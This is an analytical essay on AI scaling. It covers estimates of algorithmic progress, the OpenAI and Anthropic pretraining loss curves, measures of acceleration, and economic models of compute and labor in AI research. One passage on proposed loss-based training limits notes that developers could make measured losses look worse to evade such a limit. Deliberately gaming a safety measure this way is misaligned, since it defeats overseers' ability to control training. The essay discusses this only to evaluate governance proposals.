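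The best-known historical estimate assumes that gains are the same at every scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, collected the losses of 231 models from 2012 to 2023 on Wikipedia articles and an older standard text collection. They fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which each parameter and each token counts for more every year. For example, the effective number of parameters is N × e^(g(Y − Y₀)), where N is the actual number of parameters, Y is the year, Y₀ is the reference year and g is the rate of improvement.

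By this estimate, the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3), which compounds to about a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2014 to 2023. Physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so effective compute, the product of the two, grew about 22 billion times.

They also estimated that scaling accounted for 60% to 95% of the reduction in loss, and better methods for the rest. Scaling's share grew over time, from 59% of the improvement between a 2012 network and a 2016 LSTM to 93% of the improvement between a 2018 Transformer and GPT-3.

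Ho and colleagues doubted the total of 22,000. No pair of models in their data showed a gain of even 10,000, and they suspected that some improvements help only large models. They also couldn't separate the effects of better training text from those of better use of the same text. Ho has since acknowledged that the analysis also mistakenly treats all developers as equally efficient at any given time. Correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth of the original figure.

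### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for individual improvements that could together account for the factor of 22,000. They started with ablations, experiments that remove one improvement at a time to measure its contribution. In a small Transformer, they tested changes to the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule and several parts of the network. Most reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

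All the tested changes together, including the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7-fold, so the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs (2-fold), better datasets (3-fold) and better ways of splitting text into tokens (1.6-fold) raises the total to about 76-fold, which is still about 290 times too small.

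The team then compared how LSTMs and Transformers improve with compute. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to get within 3.4 of the loss floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. A Transformer without four of the improvements made since 2017 had nearly the same scaling exponent as a modern one. Those improvements lowered the loss curve, but only the switch from LSTMs to Transformers made it clearly steeper.

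Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which the team takes as the typical budget of a notable model in 2023, gives these gains:

| Change | Gain |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's split | 352 |
| From Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's | 3.7 |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 |
| Total | about 3,360 |

The first two changes account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. The remaining factor of 2.6 amounts to only about 9% a year, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). For a training run of just 10¹⁶ FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that better methods may have reduced the compute needed by a factor of 20 in about a decade, less than the factor of 32 that chips would have gained under Moore's law.

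Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the team had to extrapolate by a factor of about 100,000 to get these figures. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, about twice the current figure. LSTMs might also have done better with more tuning, since researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. The main conclusion, that the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain, is more robust than the total. It still held when the team made the difference between the exponents 25% larger or smaller.

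### Why "algorithms or compute" is a false choice

If a method's gain grows with compute, there is no single way to divide the credit between them. Suppose a developer switches to the method with the exponent of 0.12 and also increases its compute from 1,000 to 1,000,000. The credit depends on which change we count first:

| Order | Credit to the new method | Credit to more compute |
|---|---|---|
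| New method first | 4 times | 4,000 times |
| More compute first | 16 times | 1,000 times |

Either way, effective compute grows about 16,000-fold. In Gundlach's extrapolation, most of the improvement came from combining Transformers with larger training runs. A developer who adopted Transformers but kept training tiny models would have gained less than tenfold, and one who scaled LSTMs up to 2023 levels of compute would have wasted more than 99% of it.

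The measured rate of progress also depends on which architecture is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with more compute each year. Their efficiency seems to improve by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but by zero relative to ordinary Transformers, because their advantage over those stays twofold as compute grows.

Forecasters often multiply the growth rates of compute and efficiency as if they were independent. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), for example, multiplies yearly factors of 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the result down to tenfold growth in effective compute. This may describe the past well enough, but the factor for algorithms could shrink if compute stopped growing.

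The benefit of more compute also depends on methods in a way that efficiency figures don't capture. Very large training runs can become unstable or run out of memory, and much research goes into preventing this. A technique that keeps a large run from failing may save no compute in a small one. Beren (2026), in *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems*, accepts that larger models trained with more compute get better, but says that achieving this is harder than people now assume.

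### Better data and better models

Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments with training data, but they cite a September 2026 study that tested data and model design separately. The study took a public recipe for building and training a model from each year between 2019 and 2025 and combined these recipes with public datasets from the same years. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from an open copy of GPT-2's web text to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. The training runs used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP.

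The researchers compared the models by their average scores on ten mostly multiple-choice tests, because the models had trained on different text and comparing their losses wouldn't have been fair. At the largest budget, six years of improvements in data raised the average score by 12.0, and six years of improvements in models raised it by 3.7.

Together, the newest data and recipe improved efficiency by 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years, less than the 44 times that multiplying their separate gains would give. The annual rate is well below the one Ho and colleagues estimated, partly because runs this small would miss most of any gain that depends on scale.

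The researchers also doubt that data matters this much more than model design in large models. A small model can learn only a little, so it benefits from carefully chosen text, while a large one can use a much wider range. Heavy filtering could also leave so little text that a large model would have to train on it dozens of times, which can do more harm than using lower-quality text.

The ranking of the datasets also depends on the choice of tests. These were fairly easy and written in ordinary English, which favors data that resembles them. The Pile, a varied collection that includes scientific papers, legal opinions and computer code, did worse than the 2019 web text. The datasets might have ranked differently on programming tests.

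Larger experiments comparing datasets have given mixed results. Gundlach and colleagues cite one comparison, using runs of 10²⁰ to 10²² FLOP, that reported a tenfold gain for its own dataset. Most of the older web datasets it tested were within a factor of three of each other.

### What explains the differences between commercial models

Experiments with public recipes can't show how much companies gain from methods they keep secret. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated this from the results of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, using the formula

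ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the score corrected for guessing, and the left-hand side is its log-odds. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 30% to about 49%. The period term measures progress shared by all developers, the developer term measures the effect of each company's own methods, and the remainder is specific to each model.

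Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, and 47% was specific to individual models. Differences between developers accounted for most of the rest, and shared progress for only a few percent. Among ten major developers, compute explained 45% of the variation.

The team also broke down two changes over time. One is the improvement in the best model, from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which raised the top score from 30% to 85%. The other is the shrinking amount of compute that major developers needed to score at least 15%:

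| Change in log-odds due to | Best model | Smallest model scoring at least 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| The particular model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

(The first column doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.)

At the frontier, compute grew almost 5,000-fold, which accounts for more than 100% of the improvement. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of the earlier model's performance and 88% of the later one's to compute. Below the frontier, the compute needed to score 15% fell by a factor of 50, and shared progress and developers' own methods contributed about equally. If small developers are included, the factor is close to 8,000.

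Progress shared across developers alone made compute 7.5 times as effective between the first and last periods in the data. Efficiency also varied among developers, with Microsoft using compute about 60 times as efficiently as small developers and DeepSeek 2.3 times as efficiently. Even two models from the same company could differ in efficiency by a factor of 40.

The frontier result probably overstates the role of compute. It relies on an outside estimate of about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-4.5, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch lists. If GPT-4.5 used a tenth of that estimate, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1. This would also explain most of the large negative number for the particular model, because GPT-4.5 would no longer look so inefficient.

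Compute also seems to help less among the larger models from major developers, where a tenfold increase added only 0.47 to the log-odds. With both corrections, compute contributes roughly 1.3. That is still more than shared progress (0.8) or the difference between OpenAI's and Meta's methods (0.7), but compute no longer accounts for nearly everything. Compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier when the team left out all the outside estimates.

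The study leaves out reasoning models, so it doesn't cover the gains from reinforcement learning and longer answers described in the previous section. When the ten excluded models are included, progress at the frontier appears less dependent on scale.

### The case that scale matters less than people think

The AI researcher Sara Hooker is a leading critic of the belief that more compute reliably produces better AI. Her essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* cites small models that beat much larger ones. Llama 3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM 176B with 4.5% of the parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

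Hooker attributes much of the recent progress to techniques that add little training compute, such as training models to follow instructions, letting them reason step by step, and distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one. She also argues that scaling laws reliably predict only pretraining loss. The evidence on individual skills partly supports her, but forecasts of average scores have been more accurate than her claim implies.

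Her comparisons of model size are weaker evidence about compute. A model with 8 billion parameters takes 4 × 10²³ FLOP to train at about 1,040 tokens per parameter, the median ratio for models of its size. That is more than GPT-3 used, although GPT-3 had 22 times as many parameters. Many small models therefore take a large amount of compute to train, because they are trained on so much text.

Distillation makes small models seem to need less training compute than they do. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the performance of a larger model, BERT, with 3% of its training compute. But estimates of training compute usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model first. Distillation is a good way to reduce the compute needed for an existing ability, but by itself it doesn't produce a more capable model than the best one available.

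Results from Mertens and colleagues suggest that better methods explain why small models can now do what only large ones could before, while compute explains more of the progress in the best models. In *Reflections on 2025*, Albanie gives an example of scale overtaking clever design. In early 2021, a simple system pretrained with far more compute beat the specialized networks he had spent months designing at Oxford.

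Some AI rules apply only to models trained with more than a fixed amount of compute, an approach Hooker questioned in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). Even if compute remains the main driver of progress at the frontier, models below any such threshold become more capable as methods improve.

### What counts as algorithmic progress

Published rates of efficiency progress often look alike but measure different things. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to reach GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 from 2019 to 2026. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates how much better algorithms lower the cost of running a model, not training it. Converted to yearly rates, the estimates are:

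| Source | What the estimate measures | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | Compute for a given loss | 2.7 times |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training time for GPT-2's loss | 2.5 times |
| Mertens and colleagues | Compute for a given exam score, shared progress only | about 3.5 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running a model with a given score | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Compute for a given level of ability, including later training | 10 times (best guess; 80% range 2 to 50) |

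Steven Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), argues that the similar numbers give a false impression of agreement. He divides the improvements into five kinds:

- Changes to the learning algorithm itself, such as network design and optimizers. Apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla's split, he thinks these have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year.
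- Methods that let models handle long passages. He considers these very important but doesn't know how to put a number on them.
- Engineering for particular chips and training setups. This can save a lot at first but has a ceiling, because no chip can exceed 100% of its peak speed.
- Better data, including text written by experts or by stronger models.
- New ways of training and using models, such as reinforcement learning and long reasoning, which a single efficiency figure can't describe.

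Byrnes also warns against counting the same gain twice. Suppose a company gets 60% of its chips' peak speed, then buys more chips and drops to 40% because they are harder to coordinate. Its engineers bring the figure back to 60%. The company could call this a 1.5-fold gain in efficiency, but an outsider who had already counted the new chips at 60% would be counting that gain twice. Byrnes suspects that this partly explains a 2025 guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold each year. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei has years of experience with them.

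As a check, Byrnes considered nanochat, a small open project that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, while training nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. He suggests that the drop could combine factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 2.5 from engineering, 5 from better learning algorithms and 8 from better data. These are guesses, but the last two are fairly close to the 3.7 and 12.0 that the experiment with public recipes and datasets measured seven months later. If his breakdown is right, only a factor of 40 came from using fewer operations, and the remaining factor of 15 came from making each operation cheaper.

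## How growth in compute relates to the yearly pace of progress

The fifth claim, that more skill each year amounts to faster progress, mixes up how good the best models are with how quickly they improve. Loss depends on training compute, so the yearly fall in loss depends on how fast that compute grows.

### What it takes to go faster

Epoch AI currently estimates that compute for the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. OpenAI's training compute grew at a similar rate, rising about a hundredfold in the nearly three years between GPT-3 and GPT-4. With Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.050, fivefold growth multiplies the loss by 5^(−0.050), or 0.923, so the loss falls by 7.7% a year.

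Now suppose one of two otherwise identical developers doubles its compute once, at the start, and both then grow fivefold a year:

| Year | Compute | Loss | Compute after one doubling | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2.50 | 2 | 2.41 |
| 1 | 5 | 2.31 | 10 | 2.23 |
| 2 | 25 | 2.13 | 50 | 2.06 |
| 3 | 125 | 1.96 | 250 | 1.90 |

The developer with more compute stays 3.4% ahead, but its loss falls at the same rate, 7.7% a year. Its lead in time is log 2 / log 5, or 0.43 years, so the doubling brought every later model forward by about five months without increasing the yearly rate of progress.

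To double the pace, the developer has to fit two years of growth into each year, which means 25-fold growth. Tenfold growth isn't enough, because growth factors multiply:

| Growth in compute per year | Fall in loss per year | Time gained by one extra doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3.4% | 12 months |
| 3 times | 5.3% | 7.6 months |
| 5 times | 7.7% | 5.2 months |
| 10 times | 10.9% | 3.6 months |
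| 25 times | 14.9% | 2.6 months |

The last column doesn't depend on the exponent. The developer would have reached the same point after 0.43 years of ordinary growth, no matter how much a doubling of compute helps.

The middle column depends on the exponent and on whether the loss has a floor. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, fivefold yearly growth in compute removes about 25% of the loss above the floor every year, but the total loss falls by a smaller percentage each year. Starting from Chinchilla's 1.97, the total loss would fall by 2.0% in the first year, 1.5% in the second and 1.1% in the third.

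Better methods also speed up progress. If efficiency improves 2.7-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and physical compute grows fivefold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold and the loss falls by about 12% a year. Doubling that pace would take 182-fold annual growth in effective compute. If physical compute still grew only fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 36-fold a year, which is 3.6 times as fast as 2.7-fold on a logarithmic scale.

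Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes a similar calculation and gets a factor of 2.5 to 3. The factor is 3 if the calculation credits half of the original growth to methods, and 2.5 if it credits two-thirds.

### What limits the growth of compute

Developers can only keep up fivefold growth if their spending, electricity and chip supply all keep growing too.

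Money is probably the easiest limit to see. If each dollar buys 1.5 times as much computation every year, the figure *From AGI to ASI* uses, fivefold yearly growth in compute requires spending to grow 3.3-fold a year. OpenAI is roughly tripling its computing budget for 2026, which is close to that rate. But three more years of tripling would take the budget from $50 billion to $1.35 trillion, more than any company's current annual revenue.

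A training run the size of Grok 4's, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would occupy about 195,000 H100 chips for 100 days at 30% of peak speed. If training compute grew fivefold a year, a run of the same length three years later would need 125 times as many chips, or about 24 million. That is 14 times all the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and the equipment around it, so the original run would draw about 270 megawatts and the later one 34 gigawatts. Newer chips do more computation with each unit of energy, but if that efficiency improved by 40% a year, the later run would still need about 12 gigawatts, roughly the output of a dozen large nuclear reactors.

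These figures are rough, and a developer can ease the limits somewhat. It could run the training for 200 days, which halves the number of chips and the power needed. It could also give final training runs a larger share of its research computing. Raising that share from 10% to 40% would make the next run four times larger, equal to about ten months of progress at fivefold yearly growth in compute. But neither change can be repeated for long, so they raise compute without sustaining its growth.

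Progress can slow even while spending on computers sets records. If growth in compute slowed to twofold a year, the largest run would still set a new record every year, but with the 0.050 exponent, loss would fall by 3.4% a year instead of 7.7%.

### OpenAI's loss curve

In November 2026 Pachocki published the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models, the most detailed record of this kind from a leading developer up to then. OpenAI had measured them all on the same set of code from its own software, which it had kept out of the models' training text. Some of the values, as overfeed.news and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) report them, are:

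| Model | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 2.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 2.4 |
| The model that began producing major mathematical results | about 0.76 | 2.1 |

(The losses are much lower than those in earlier sections because code is more predictable than ordinary prose.)

Cotra and Denain, writing for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by date, leaving out an unreleased internal model that OpenAI had also plotted. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. The ratio depends on how the lines are fitted, and Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) gives METR's range as four to ten times.

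The difference matters for forecasts. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, OpenAI would reach that range in five to six months at the newer pace, but in about three years at the older one. The newer pace is based on less than a year of models, so projecting it even six months ahead is risky.

The older pace, an average drop in loss of 0.022 a year, was also uneven. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which came out less than a year apart, and then by less than 0.01 in the 14 months between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The fall in 2026 could be another isolated drop, a lasting increase in pace, or some of both.

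OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 with a loss of 0.876, and thezvi notes that GPT-5.5, a model from 2026, has a similar loss. Part of the steep fall in 2026 therefore only brought loss back to a level that OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. From GPT-4.5 to the model at 0.76, which existed by November 2026, loss fell by at least 0.066 a year. That is still three times the older rate, but much less than seven times.

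### Why the curve bent in 2026

The horizontal axis of OpenAI's chart shows time, not compute. Suppose a developer trains its models with the same amount of compute for two years, then catches up with the fivefold trend in six months. Its loss would stay flat and then fall steeply when plotted against dates, but the same models would lie on a single unbroken line when plotted against compute. The bend in OpenAI's curve therefore isn't evidence that compute has become more effective at lowering loss.

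OpenAI may have paused in scaling up pretraining and then done a series of larger runs. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, notes that OpenAI president Greg Brockman described a model called Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw also says it was widely known that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during those two years. In this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied its accumulated research, and then used its growing supply of chips for several larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra fit this timing, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three or four months. gw doesn't consider this account proven but thinks any other explanation should have to improve on it.

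A rough calculation suggests that a pause could explain the whole drop without any new source of progress. Lowering the loss from GPT-4o's 0.904 to 0.76 takes about 32 times as much effective compute if the exponent is 0.050. It takes about 13 times as much if the exponent is 0.067, the value read from OpenAI's earlier chart for GPT-4, which also measured loss on code. Two years of postponed growth, at fivefold a year, would multiply compute by 25, and two years of better methods at Ho and colleagues' rate would add another factor of 7. But OpenAI hasn't published the compute behind each point, and nobody outside the company knows the right exponent for this set of code.

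The calculation also can't separate the effect of larger runs from that of accumulated research. Raschka expects some of the gains in pretraining to come from unglamorous work, such as deciding how much code to include in the training text. He has asked for a chart of loss against training compute, which would help to separate the two. If the points followed the old line, larger runs would explain the drop in loss, whereas points below it would mean that OpenAI's methods or data had improved.

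Another possible explanation is that AI systems helped with the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attributes most of a recent speed-up at Anthropic to such help. This help may have contributed at OpenAI too, but it doesn't readily explain such a sudden bend. If Brockman's description is right, much of the research behind Spud was done before AI agents were very capable. Anthropic's loss curve also bends less clearly, even though METR found the effect at Anthropic.

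Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape may be an artifact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but accepts that it could be true, and notes that OpenAI admits its set of test code is small. A small set makes each value less certain, but all the models were tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard passage would affect them all to some extent, and chance alone is unlikely to produce a long run of better results.

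OpenAI switched to a larger vocabulary between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which changed how the models split text into tokens, and it isn't clear whether the chart corrects for this. Suppose the new vocabulary divides the same code into 5% fewer tokens. The loss per token then goes up by about 5% even if the model predicts the code equally well. In the old units, GPT-4o's loss would be about 0.86 instead of 0.90, so models would have improved during the stretch that looks flat. Loss would then have fallen by roughly 0.036 a year before 2026, and the later pace would be about four times as fast instead of seven. This correction would make the bend smaller but wouldn't remove it, because the switch happened almost two years before the bend.

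Ord also objected that recent models train more heavily on code, but this made little difference among the open models that Ivanov tested. However, Ivanov's sample included none of the OpenAI models on the chart, and a company that changed its training mix sharply in 2026 could be an exception.

A pause followed by larger runs and better methods seems the most likely main cause, because it fits both the timing and the size of the drop. If this is right, OpenAI's loss should fall more slowly once the company has caught up, unless its compute or methods keep improving at the recent rate.

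### Anthropic's curve

Kaplan responded in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's pretraining losses. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but METR considers the change less clear than at OpenAI, according to Techkoll. This may be partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling in the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. If so, OpenAI's sharper change reflects slower progress before 2026 as well as faster progress afterward.

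The two companies' losses can't be compared directly, because each company tests its models on its own code, and one company's code may be easier to predict. oaoage reports that only the slopes are comparable.

Even identical test code wouldn't solve the problem, because loss per token depends on how a model divides text into tokens. Davidmanheim (2026) says in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token. With 30% more tokens, a model that predicted the code exactly as well as GPT-4o would have a loss of 0.69 per token instead of 0.90, and 0.69 is within Pachocki's range for new transformative abilities.

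Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens removes this difference if both companies use the same text, but it wouldn't make the existing curves comparable. Comparing slopes is safer, but only if each company keeps using the same test and the same way of splitting text into tokens. The same absolute fall can also mean different things on different code, because a fall of 0.05 is a larger share of the removable loss on code with a high floor than on code with a low one.

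### Acceleration in broader measures

Epoch AI found that the best models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) started rising nearly twice as fast in April 2024, almost two years before OpenAI's loss began to fall steeply.

Progress on longer tasks sped up at about the same time. METR also measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model can complete about half the time. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons used to double every 7 months (about 3.3-fold growth a year), but doubled about every 3.5 months (about tenfold a year) for models released from 2024 onward.

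These changes came when developers began to release reasoning models. Epoch AI cautions that, within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning and spent more compute on each answer, and models wrote out their reasoning. The timing alone can't show which change mattered most. Progress sped up on three of the four measures Epoch AI examined. The fourth, based on a set of machine-learning problems called WeirdML V2, followed a single straight line. Models taking that test get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, so it may not measure the skills that recent reinforcement learning has improved.

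Whether progress appears to accelerate also depends on the scale used to measure it. A statistical model sets the spacing of ECI points, so a 10-point gain at the top may not represent the same improvement as a 10-point gain lower down. Researchers usually judge time horizons by how quickly they double, and judge loss by its absolute or proportional fall. A developer can improve steadily on one of these scales while speeding up or slowing down on another. Comparing when each measure changed pace is more informative than comparing how much it changed.

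Epoch AI's scores for OpenAI's models from around the time of the bend in loss show how little the two measures moved together:

| Model | Release | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | 156.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 |

OpenAI's best score rose by 14.7 points a year from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and by 15.1 points a year from GPT-5.2 Pro to GPT-5.4 Pro. The bend falls within the second period. Each score is uncertain by about 2 or 3 points, and the table ends a month after the bend, so it can't rule out a later change. But METR also reports no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own METR Capability Index.

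In a research note from December 2026, which Techkoll summarizes, three METR researchers propose an explanation. A model's score depends on how well its base model predicts text, but also on how much it gains from writing longer answers. Both indices let models write at length. OpenAI's models could therefore have improved mainly by using longer answers better until 2026, and mainly through better base models after that. If the first source of progress added 13 points a year and the second 2, and these later changed to 5 and 10, the index would rise by 15 points a year throughout while the loss curve bent sharply. (The split is invented.)

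The explanation requires one source of progress to slow down about as much as the other speeds up. That could be a coincidence, or it could happen because a developer with limited chips and staff has to take resources from one kind of training to expand another. Researchers could test this by giving models a small, fixed number of tokens for each answer. If the explanation is right, scores should have sped up in 2026 and much less in 2024. WeirdML V2 scores did not accelerate in 2024, which fits that prediction, but the benchmark limits attempts and tools, not necessarily the length of answers. METR describes its notes as unfinished and less reviewed than its research reports.

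METR reported that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025, as measured by Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. As nostalgebraist points out, they had not sped up in 2024, so the overall acceleration that year came from OpenAI. When Anthropic later sped up, it caught up with OpenAI and took the lead. Because each company accelerated only once, the industry didn't become four times as fast.

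Some of Anthropic's acceleration may be a one-time jump in level. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws the chart to mark the arrival of Mythos, a family of models larger than Anthropic's previous largest, Opus. The data fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues in its assessment against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller change in slope would still change the forecast. At METR's newer rate of about 29 points a year, a 10-point lead equals about four months of progress. If part of the measured acceleration was a jump, extending the steeper line would treat that one-time gain as if it recurred every year.

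The evidence is hard to judge from outside. METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The public evidence supports faster progress at Anthropic, but doesn't show how long it will last or how much of it came from growth in compute.

### Limits based on loss

Pachocki published OpenAI's losses partly to support a proposal for "common limits". Developers would agree not to train beyond a certain level, based on loss and other measurements, until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A limit on loss would cover gains from better pretraining methods, which a limit on compute would miss. But it wouldn't cover later training, and Ivanov estimates that it could at most halve the pace of progress, if his results for open models also apply to the leading closed ones. *The Case Against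 a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports Anthropic's concern that developers would turn to more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems, and use the wait to find better ways to train. Developers could also make their losses look worse. Ivanov's extreme example is a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss on ordinary text but could still be very capable. Davidmanheim thinks loss is harder to manipulate than most other measures, but agrees that a limit on pretraining alone isn't enough.

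## Compute as an input to AI research

Compute also speeds up progress indirectly, through research. Developers need chips to test which new methods work, and increasingly to run AI systems that write code, monitor experiments and suggest changes. A company could improve its models faster by buying more chips, even if it never trained a larger model, if the chips let it find better methods sooner.

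### How much compute goes to experiments

Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024, which leaves about nine dollars for experiments and other development for every dollar of final training. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a figure for the same year from the news site The Information, according to which OpenAI spent one dollar on research compute for every three on training. The two ratios differ by a factor of 27, probably because "training" in the second includes much more than the final runs of released models.

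The number of experiments a compute budget can cover depends on how large each one has to be. If researchers can learn what they need from small runs, they might run a thousand of them with the compute that one full-size test would use. But Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable improvements of the past decade barely show up in small runs.

### When only the labor grows

AI agents could soon give developers far more research labor, and it isn't obvious how much this helps if the compute for experiments stays the same. Whitfill and Wu describe the problem with a production function, a formula that economists use to calculate output from several inputs:

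F = [g × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−g) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research output, K is the compute for experiments, L is research labor (human or AI), and g is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, the formula becomes

F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L)

which is the harmonic mean of compute and labor. Start with both equal to 1. Ten times the labor gives 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8 times the output. Even unlimited labor only removes the second term, so output can never more than double. When σ is 1 or higher there is no such ceiling:

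| Labor, with compute fixed | Output, σ = 0.5 | Output, σ = 1 | Output, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 | 1.82 | 3.16 | 4.33 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

In the σ = 0.5 column, doubling the compute doubles the ceiling, so the supply of chips would limit how far AI labor can speed up research. The three columns are nearly the same when labor doubles but differ enormously when it grows a hundredfold. Experience with modest changes in labor therefore can't reliably predict the effect of a very large one.

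AI labor also uses compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat human labor, compute for experiments, compute for running agents and compute for training as four possible bottlenecks. A developer with a fixed number of chips can run more agents only by using less compute for experiments or training.

The human bottleneck has a ceiling of its own. Suppose that AI labor is unlimited but can do only a share α of research tasks, and that people concentrate on the rest. By a formula in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, research capacity can then grow by a factor of at most

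1 / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ))

where σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and is below 1. If research needs its tasks in nearly fixed proportions (σ close to 0), agents that can do half of them could at most double capacity, and agents that can do 90% could raise it tenfold. With σ = 0.5 the limits are 4 and 100. This formula has no term for experiments, which could hold research back sooner.

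Substitution matters most for the extreme form of recursive self-improvement (RSI), the prediction that AI systems will improve themselves faster and faster without any new chips. In Whitfill and Wu's model, the quality of a developer's methods, A, grows at a rate proportional to A^φ × F^λ, where φ reflects whether good ideas get easier or harder to find and λ allows for wasted effort when many researchers work in parallel. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps F, and growth can run away only if φ is above 1. But then a constant human staff could have produced runaway growth too, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible. If σ is above 1, growth can run away as long as φ + λ is above 1.

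### Attempts to measure substitution

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from how developers' purchases changed with prices. Between 2014 and 2024, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. Developers who could easily replace labor with compute should therefore have bought far more compute per employee. In 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices was associated with about 2.6% more compute per employee. The resulting estimate of σ is 2.58, which means compute and labor can easily replace each other.

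They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest training run. If research compute and the largest run both grow tenfold, a developer can run no more of these experiments than before. They estimated σ at −0.10 with this version. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

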